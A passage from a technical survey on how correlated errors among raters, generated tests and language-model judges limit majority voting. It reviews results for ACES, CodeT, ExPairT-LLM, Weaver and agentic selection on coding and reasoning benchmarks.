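In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, every program handles about 99% of the inputs correctly, and at most 10% of programs fail on any other input. The average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. The correlation between two programs' failures is only 0.03, but because failures are so rare, two programs fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A majority vote needs 17 programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, instead of the five it would need if failures were independent.

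Adding program versions to a majority vote makes it less accurate on any input where more than half of the possible programs fail, and the same is true of adding raters on items that more than half of possible raters get wrong. Suppose all possible raters judge the same 40% of items correctly, but two thirds of them are wrong about each remaining item. The average rater is right 60% of the time, but the accuracy of the majority vote approaches 40% as the panel grows.

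### Shared errors among language models

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. In a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates for each type of answer and level of difficulty, the majority was right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

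People disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" are matters of opinion. But the nine judges were also equivalent to only two independent votes on a benchmark with fixed correct answers. They were right 92.7% of the time on that benchmark, while the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time.

Kohli's panel included models as old as GPT-4o. Newer judges may well be more accurate, but they may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

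Other tasks show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models forecast 568 questions, and their errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, so together they gave about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because an unforeseeable outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face the same difficulty, and their errors typically have a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3.

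### Checking a pool for shared errors

To detect shared mistakes, one can check how often raters agree on items whose true status is known, separately for good and bad items. For example, if two tests make independent mistakes, the share of incorrect programs that pass both should be close to the product of the tests' separate pass rates on those programs. A much larger share means that the tests miss the same bugs.

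Mixing good and bad items can make independent raters look dependent. The conditionally independent tests in the earlier pool pass 95% of correct programs and 60% of incorrect ones. On a balanced set, nearly all their errors therefore fall on incorrect programs, and the errors have a correlation of 0.34. With that correlation, the formula gives 500 of these tests the weight of fewer than three independent votes.

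The spread of the programs' pass shares gives k, the effective number of votes in a whole pool. The average vote has variance σ²/k, so k is σ² divided by the observed variance of the pass shares. In the earlier labelled sample of 20 correct and 20 incorrect programs, the average pass shares were 62% and 47%, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.15. So k is at most 0.62 × 0.38/0.10² ≈ 24 on the correct programs and 0.47 × 0.53/0.15² ≈ 11 on the incorrect ones. With 20 programs of each kind, the variances are uncertain by about a third, which is still precise enough to distinguish 11 votes from 500.

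Next, look for blocks of near-identical columns in the vote matrix, which requires no known answers. Such blocks often have an obvious cause, such as tests that all try an empty list or two judges that run on the same underlying model. However, accurate raters also have similar columns, because they all track the truth. The covariances can help to separate the two explanations. Under conditional independence, the covariance of raters j and k is π(1 − π)δⱼδₖ, so for any four raters

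C₁₂C₃₄ = C₁₃C₂₄ = C₁₄C₂₃.

If half the items are good and all four raters have δ = 0.6, every covariance is 0.09, and the products C₁₂C₃₄, C₁₃C₂₄ and C₁₄C₂₃ are all 0.0081. If raters 1 and 2 also share errors that raise C₁₂ to 0.15, C₁₂C₃₄ becomes 0.0135 and the other two products don't change. With 200 items the covariances are noisy, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of shared errors. But if the product containing a pair's covariance differs from the other two in many groups of four, that pair probably shares errors.

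A final check is whether accuracy stops rising as raters are added. To test this, one can draw random subsets of 1, 3, 5 and more raters and score each subset's majority vote on the items with known answers. If accuracy levels off far below what Condorcet's theorem predicts for independent raters, the additional raters are mostly repeating the same errors. In Kohli's panel, five judges provided 90% as many effective votes as all nine. Without known answers, one can see only whether the verdicts stop changing, which also happens when the raters settle on a shared mistake.

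### Errors that leave no trace in the votes

If every rater is wrong about an item, its row in the vote matrix is the same as if the item had the opposite status and every rater were right. Suppose 100 raters are all right about the same 95% of the good items and the same 95% of the bad items, and all wrong about the rest. Their mean δ is 0.9, so they easily meet the average condition. But 100 perfect raters would cast the same votes if the other 5% of items had the opposite status. A positive mean δ rules out swapping the statuses of all the items, but not of only a few.

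The same problem arises with numerical scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that averaging does not remove an error common to all judges, and that neither the scores nor the judges' disagreement can identify it without an outside reference or further assumptions. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied models that simulate how people in different countries answer questions, and found that 58% of the variance in the models' errors was common to all of them.

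Agreement is still evidence that an answer is right. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), answers below a consistency threshold of 80% had about eight times the odds of being wrong compared with those above it. But most answers were above the threshold, so reviewing only those below it would have missed 60% of the errors.

Asking the raters additional questions can expose some shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, and we can detect it without knowing which claim is true. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. If they also both accept the true claim in six of those ten, the check finds six shared errors. It misses the other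 four, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as correct answers would be. After a correction for the models' general tendency to say yes, the check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers, depending on the dataset. For code, one could ask a judge whether a program is correct and, in a separate session, whether it contains a bug.

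### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to merge duplicates, either by keeping one column from each block or by dividing one vote among its members. This works well for exact copies, such as one model queried under three names. It can hurt accuracy when the columns are similar because the raters are good. Counting passes works well with fifty perfect tests and 99 that pass programs by coin flip, but the fifty have identical columns. Merging them leaves the earlier pool of one perfect test and 99 coin flips, in which counting passes barely beats chance.

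Mixing raters from different sources is a popular way to reduce shared mistakes, but it often helps less than expected. In Kohli's panel, the error correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes from 2.2 to 1.9.

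A formula that Gorbett and colleagues use shows why lower correlation may achieve little. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two raters each err 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both err 9.8% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, but if the more independent rater errs 25% of the time, it is 9.5%. In experiments with classifiers that read 15 models' internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of classifier, but the rate at which both accepted false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

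Changing what the raters see may matter more than using raters from different developers. In Konstantinou and colleagues' study, models caught more faults when they wrote tests without seeing the code. Ma and colleagues found that people's faulty programs contain more varied errors than models' faulty programs do. Their test-writing system improved when it drew on people's correct and incorrect solutions, but this approach needs existing solutions, which a new problem usually lacks.

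Another approach is to model the dependence, for example by assuming that each block of raters shares a hidden cause of error. Methods that assume conditional independence treat agreement caused by shared errors as evidence of accuracy. Three copies of one judge always agree, which under that assumption would imply that all three are perfect. Kohli found that Dawid and Skene's alternating estimation lowered accuracy on the sentence pairs from 72.0% to 70.7% and closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting on any dataset. The Weaver system of Saad-Falcon and colleagues also assumes conditional independence when it estimates its judges' error rates.

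Estimating the correlations takes a lot of data. A pool of 500 tests has 124,750 pairs, and 200 programs are far too few to estimate every pair's correlation well. Kohli also tried weights based on the judges' error correlations, measured on items with known answers. These weights closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on another. A model of the blocks also can't detect an error that every rater shares, because no rater disagrees with the others.

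Of these remedies, only obtaining some correct answers can reveal a unanimous error. The items checked should include a random sample of those on which the raters agree. If 60 such items contain no errors, the error rate among unanimous verdicts is below 5% with 95% confidence. Using more judges does not remove the need for correct answers. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting for its bias can at best halve the number of correct answers needed.

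The known answers also have to come from the right items. *Wrong Together* used data from some countries to estimate the simulators' common error on each question, then subtracted it in other countries, which reduced the mean error from 0.194 to 0.129. Applying each correction to a different question made the error larger than with no correction. Similarly, answers from solved programming problems can show how often a model misreads a specification, but not whether it has misread a new one. To check that, someone has to compare the new specification with at least one program or test from the same problem.

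## Results with generated tests and model-based judges

Benchmarks come with known answers, so researchers can hide the answers from a method, let it choose from the votes alone, and count how often it chose correctly. They can also use the answers to check whether the method's condition held, although most studies check only part of that condition.

### ACES on short programming problems

Sun and colleagues tested ACES, which weights each test by how well it agrees with the others, on three sets of Python problems. HumanEval has 164 short problems, HumanEval+ grades the same problems more strictly, and MBPP has 427. GPT-3.5-Turbo had written about 200 programs and 500 tests for each problem. The table gives Pass@1, the share of problems on which the top-ranked program was correct:

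| Way of choosing | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random program | 68.38% | 58.75% | 66.80% |
| CodeT | 78.05% | 67.87% | 71.90% |
| Majority vote | 80.49% | 69.51% | 68.62% |
| ACES-C | 82.93% | 71.34% | 71.19% |
| ACES-O | 84.15% | 74.39% | 72.37% |

ACES-O beat majority vote by 6 problems on HumanEval, 8 on HumanEval+ and 16 on MBPP. HumanEval and HumanEval+ used the same programs and tests and differed only in grading, so the first two results are not separate trials. A single GPT-4 program was correct 81.48%, 70.52% and 71.26% of the time on the three benchmarks, about as often as a majority vote over 200 programs from the previous model generation.

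ACES-O's lead over ACES-C is less secure. ACES-O needs several settings, while ACES-C needs none, and Sun and colleagues used different settings for different benchmarks. Changing a setting within a wide range moved Pass@1 by up to two points, which is more than ACES-O's 1.2-point lead on HumanEval and MBPP.

Evidence from outside the vote matrix also helped. DS³, which compares the programs' outputs and scores their code quality, reached 75.88% on MBPP, ahead of ACES-O. Combining it with ACES-O raised this to 76.58%, and combining it with ACES-C gave the best results on the other two benchmarks, 85.37% and 77.44%.

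Ranking by votes was less useful for anyone who could try several programs. The top five programs under every method that used only test runs included a correct one on 72% to 75% of MBPP problems, compared with 76.6% for five random programs. The top-ranked programs probably behave alike, so they tend to be right or wrong together.

### How CodeT groups programs

CodeT uses the same vote matrix but groups programs that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass, then picks a program from the group with the highest score.

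In the matrix of five tests and six programs, A and C pass the same four tests, so their group scores 2 × 4 = 8. The faulty program E also passes four tests but is alone in its group, so it scores 4. B and D score 3 each, and F scores 1. CodeT therefore picks A or C, while majority vote ties them with E.

CodeT works if correct programs behave alike and incorrect ones fail in different ways, whereas ACES depends on the quality of the tests. CodeT goes wrong when many programs share a bug. For example, two more programs with the same votes as E would raise that group's score to 12. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, CodeT beat majority vote by 14 problems on MBPP but lost to it by 4 on HumanEval. They did not measure how often a group of incorrect programs had the highest score.

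### How often the average condition held

Sun and colleagues checked the average condition by labelling every program with the benchmarks' own tests and calculating each generated test's δ. They left out problems where all or none of the programs were correct, and tests that all or none of the programs passed.

| Benchmark | Problems included | Share above the ACES threshold | Only the correct program passes | Only the incorrect program passes |
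|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 118 | 83.1% | 22.6% | 5.3% |
| HumanEval+ | 123 | 82.1% | 20.7% | 4.4% |
| MBPP | 239 | 71.1% | 30.7% | 10.2% |

The last two columns are computed over all combinations of a test, a correct program and an incorrect program. In the combinations that neither column counts, both programs pass or both fail. Subtracting one column from the other gives an average δ of 0.173, 0.163 and 0.205 for the three benchmarks. MBPP has the highest average but the lowest share of problems that meet the condition, because mean δ varies more between its problems. It ranges from −0.90 to 1.00 on MBPP, while the lowest value on the other two benchmarks is −0.42.

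Mean δ was above the threshold on 170 of the 239 MBPP problems, between zero and the threshold on 17, and zero or less on 52. On those 52, ACES-O still picked a correct program 16 times and ACES-C 9 times. This can happen because Pass@1 only requires the top-ranked program to be correct, and a random pick often succeeds when many of the programs are correct. ACES-O's shortlist of the programs that pass the most tests can also have a different mean δ from the full 200 programs.

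Nearly all of the difference between the methods came from 89 MBPP problems with a mean δ between about −0.27 and 0.37. ACES-O was right on 52 of them, ACES-C on 46 and majority vote on 35. Every method was right on at least 97% of the problems above that range, and each was right on at most one of the 14 problems below it.

Majority vote sometimes failed even when the mean δ was positive. Of the 89 problems in the middle range, 51 had a positive mean δ, so majority vote must have failed on at least 16 of those. Some failures are expected when the mean is barely above zero, but shared errors among the tests would also cause them.

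Sun and colleagues assumed conditional independence without testing it, but one of their experiments bears on it. When they drew random subsets of the tests, majority vote stopped improving at between 50 and 100 tests. If the tests were independent, the vote should keep improving on every problem with a positive mean δ until it was almost always right. Part of the plateau would appear even with independent tests, because adding tests makes the vote more reliably wrong on problems with a negative mean δ. The two ACES methods kept improving for longer, and ACES-C did better with 100 tests than majority vote did with 500.

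Adding programs could even make results worse. On MBPP, the majority-vote score fell from 70.8% with 20 programs per problem to 68.6% with 200, although the share of correct programs stayed the same. Adding incorrect programs also weakens the Pass@k bound.

### Discarding tests and weighting them

ACES-C gives zero weight to tests that disagree with the ranking produced by the others, and unequal weights to the rest. Sun and colleagues also ran a version that discarded the same tests but weighted the rest equally, to separate the two effects.

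Discarding tests without weighting the rest gained one problem over majority vote on HumanEval, none on HumanEval+ and three on MBPP. Weighting the remaining tests gained another three, three and eight problems, respectively. Discarding added at most 0.7 percentage points on any benchmark, and weighting added a little over 1.8 on each.

According to Sun and colleagues, removing misleading tests changes little because most of them have a δ close to zero. The filter also missed many of them. ACES-C gave positive weight to about half of the misleading tests on HumanEval and two thirds of those on MBPP, along with at least 94.8% of the informative tests. A filter based on the true δ of every test might have improved the results more.

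The strongly misleading tests lowered scores the most. On MBPP, the tests with a δ near −0.9 lowered majority vote's score by 5.6 points, ACES-C's by 4.9 and ACES-O's by 3.0. ACES-C has little protection against them because they distort the equal-weight ranking it starts from.

### Harder problems and newer models

Sun and colleagues also had three open-weight models from 2024 write their own programs and tests. On HumanEval, where these models already did well, the better ACES version beat majority vote by only two to four problems. LeetCodeDataset, a set of 228 harder problems, gave less orderly results:

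| Generating model | One random program | Majority vote | ACES-C | ACES-O | Problems with no correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 14.64% | 14.04% | 17.54% | 15.35% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 20.54% | 23.25% | 28.07% | 21.49% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 20.68% | 17.11% | 25.00% | 19.74% | 59% |

The last column comes from comparing the published rates for all problems with the rates for problems that had both correct and incorrect programs. No method of choosing a program could have succeeded on half or more of the problems.

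For two of the three models, majority vote did worse than a random pick. The gap was widest for DeepSeek's model. On the 77 problems where it wrote both correct and incorrect programs, a random pick was right 39% of the time, majority vote 29%, ACES-O 36% and ACES-C 52%.

ACES-C succeeded here even though it starts from the majority ranking. That ranking can be better than chance over all the programs and still put incorrect ones at the top, which would make it good enough for judging tests but bad for choosing a program. This may also explain why ACES-O was unstable. Unlike ACES-C, which uses all the programs, ACES-O uses a shortlist, and in such a pool the shortlist would contain too many convincing but incorrect programs.

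The published rates for meeting the average-rater condition cover only the GPT-3.5 pools. There is no published rate for LeetCodeDataset, where the condition seems most likely to fail.

These experiments are weak evidence about the tests that current models write. In the benchmark of Egashira and colleagues, nearly all of the best agents' tests were valid. A valid test passes every correct program, so it cannot be misleading, and the average condition should hold more often than it did for GPT-3.5. But current models also write better programs, and the incorrect ones that remain are harder to tell from correct ones. Even the best agent's valid tests missed many of the faults, so weighting the tests matters less than finding one that exposes the fault.

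### Asking for new evidence

No weighting can separate two programs that pass exactly the same tests. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *ExPairT-LLM*, introduced a method that looks for an input on which such programs differ. It works as follows:

1. Run all the programs on a few inputs and group those that give the same outputs.
2. For every two groups, ask a language model which outputs fit the task better. Keep the group with the most wins.
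3. Compare the first program in that group with each of the others by asking the model whether the two are equivalent. If the model thinks they aren't, it has to supply an input on which they differ.
4. Run both programs on that input. If their outputs really do differ, use the input to split the group and go back to step 2. If no input splits the group, return its first program.

Suppose the task is to compute the length of a string, and the first input is "Banana". Two of four programs return 6, one returns 5 and one returns 4. The model selects 6. But only one of the two programs that returned 6 measures the string, while the other returns 6 for any input. The model then generates a second input, "Apple", for which these two programs return 5 and 6, and a further comparison selects the right one.

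Each new input acts as a new rater for items that the existing raters cannot tell apart. Unlike boosting, this requires no known answers, because the model only has to detect that two programs differ, and a test run can confirm that.

On four benchmarks, the method's Pass@1 was on average 16.6% higher than CodeT's and 13.0% higher than that of B⁴, the strongest earlier method in the comparison. It also improved on the unaided results of three reasoning models, by 32.8% for o1-mini, 20.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and 18.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Comparing outputs contributed 24.6%, while searching for new inputs contributed 7.7%.

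The method assumes that the pool contains a correct program and that the model usually answers the comparisons correctly. If the model is always right, the method always returns a correct program. For a model that sometimes errs, Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen prove lower bounds on the probability of choosing the right group. Comparing outputs improved results, which is indirect evidence that the models' answers were informative on these benchmarks.

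The tournament can tolerate a few scattered mistakes, but a model that has misread the task will favour the wrong output in every comparison. The check in step 4 catches a false claim that two programs differ, but not a false claim that they are equivalent.

Gathering new evidence takes more work than reweighting old votes. With 200 programs, the method may need up to 19,900 questions of each kind, though far fewer if the programs fall into a few groups. It also works only for deterministic functions that return an explicit output.

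### Weaver and its judges

Weaver, a system by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, combines 33 raters that vote on every question. Some are language models prompted to judge whether a response is correct, and the others are reward models, which are trained to score responses. For each question in four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 responses, and Weaver picked one.

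| Way of choosing | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First response | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Top reward model on a public leaderboard | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice among the 100 | 91.9% |

The plain average did worse than taking the first response on two of the four benchmarks. Weaver scored 18.6 points higher than the plain average, but this gap overstates the benefit of weighting because Weaver also used 23 more raters. When both methods used the same raters, Weaver scored 2.4 to 10.1 points higher, with the largest difference on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

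Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tested how much known answers help. When they had every answer, keeping only the best raters beat the plain average by a mean of 3.6 points, and learning a weight for each rater beat it by 7.8. As with ACES, weighting raters helped more than discarding some. But when they learned the weights from only 1% of the answers, accuracy fell by about 20% on average, so Weaver estimates the judges' error rates mostly from the votes.

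Weaver discards weak judges first, partly because these estimates need judges of at least a baseline quality. In the method's usual applications, people write the raters as simple rules and can rewrite a bad one, whereas a pretrained judge is fixed. Discarding weak judges also protects the final vote, because the judges' individual success rates differed by up to 37.5 points and the worst can lower the combined score.

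Saad-Falcon and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt the conditional independence that the estimates assume. Adding judges brought diminishing gains, which they attribute partly to judges sharing biases on hard questions. They also explored fitting separate weights for easy and hard questions, but they sorted the questions by the observed share of correct responses, which can't be done without the answers.

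*FUSE* (2026) describes a method that needs no labels and is designed for language-model judges, which are expected to violate the usual independence assumptions. It first transforms the judges' scores so that they come closer to satisfying a weaker version of those assumptions, then estimates each judge's quality from the transformed scores. Its accuracy was competitive with that of methods that use labels, and sometimes higher.

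### Agentic systems as boosting

ACES and Weaver choose among finished answers. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Systems as Boosting Weak Reasoning Models*, analyse systems that can also choose step by step, with one language model making the proposals and judging them. Their theory has three main conditions:

- **Coverage:** at every stage, at least one of a fixed set of prompts produces a good next step with at least some minimum probability.
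- **Critics:** a critic never rejects a good step, and it rejects a bad one with probability at least β.
- **Comparators:** given a good step and a bad one, a comparator prefers the good one with probability at least ½ + σ.

Suppose the system generates k proposals, asks m critics about each, discards any proposal that a critic rejects, and then compares every remaining pair r times. If all the calls are independent, the probability of choosing a bad step is at most

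P(no good proposal) + k²(1 − β)ᵐ · exp(−2rσ²).

A bad step wins only if all m critics miss it and it then wins or ties a majority vote of r comparators against a good step. The last factor is Hoeffding's bound on the probability of that vote outcome, and k² is an upper limit on the number of pairs of one good and one bad step.

With 8 proposals, 5 critics and 5 comparisons, the second term is 2.5% if β = 0.75 and σ = 0.3. If β is 0.5, it rises to 81%, which leaves almost no guarantee.

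Despite the name, this is closer to a jury theorem than to AdaBoost, because the system does not reweight items after a mistake. As with the weak-learner assumption, however, the conditions must hold at every stage and for every pair of steps, so success on easy cases cannot make up for failure on hard ones.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues also prove that good proposals do not by themselves make good critics possible. Suppose a model proposes 100 possible steps equally often, and one of them is bad. Then 99% of its proposals are good, but the proposals would look the same whichever step was bad. No number of samples can therefore identify the bad step without outside evidence, such as the result of running a test.

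The experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks graded by hidden tests. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, wrote eight patches for each task. The critics and comparators then chose one of the eight without access to the hidden tests. Because the order of the patches affected the comparators' choices, they compared each pair in both orders, and a patch won only if it was preferred both times.

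| Way of choosing | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One patch | 67.0% |
| Critics only | 72.0% |
| Comparators only | 75.8% |
| Critics and comparators | 76.4% |
| Perfect choice among the eight | 79.0% |

The full system recovered 9.4 of the 12 points between a single patch and a perfect choice, or 78%. The starting point is slightly uncertain because a chart in the same paper lists GPT-5.4 nano's standalone rate as 69.8%. With that rate as the starting point, the system recovered 72% of the gap.

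It solved 76.4% of the tasks, matching single attempts by Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, but it needed many more calls. Asking five critics about each of eight patches takes 40 calls, and comparing all 28 pairs five times takes another 140. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, solved 82.6% and 82.0% in one attempt, more than a perfect choice among the eight patches would have solved.

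The system failed on 118 tasks. In 13 of them, it had a working patch but chose one that failed. In the other 105, none of the eight patches passed the hidden tests. With 16 patches per task instead of eight, a perfect selector would have solved only one more task.

Such a ceiling appears whenever a model has no chance of solving some tasks. Suppose it never solves 20% of them and solves each of the rest half the time, so a single attempt succeeds 40% of the time. Eight attempts then all fail 20.3% of the time, compared with 1.7% if every task had the same 40% chance, and further attempts can never bring the failure rate below 20%. Galanti (2026), in *Agentic Systems as Boosting*, a summary by one of the paper's authors, warns that an average coverage condition can hide such blind spots. Removing them takes a different model, different tools or more varied prompts.

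Some of the 105 failures may be the benchmark's fault, since OpenAI's audit found that some of its tests reject valid solutions.

The experiment only partly tested the theory's conditions. Sunkaraneni and colleagues used the hidden tests to measure coverage directly. They judged the critics and comparators by how many tasks the system solved, but did not estimate β or σ or test whether errors were independent across calls. The system also chose among complete patches in a single round, so the experiment did not test the claim that good steps add up to a solution.

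One result suggests that the condition on critics fails. The theory assumes that critics never reject good proposals, so a single rejection is enough to discard one. But the system solved the most tasks, 76.4%, when a patch needed approval from only one or two of the five critics. Requiring all five to approve lowered this to 76.0%, probably because critics sometimes reject correct patches.
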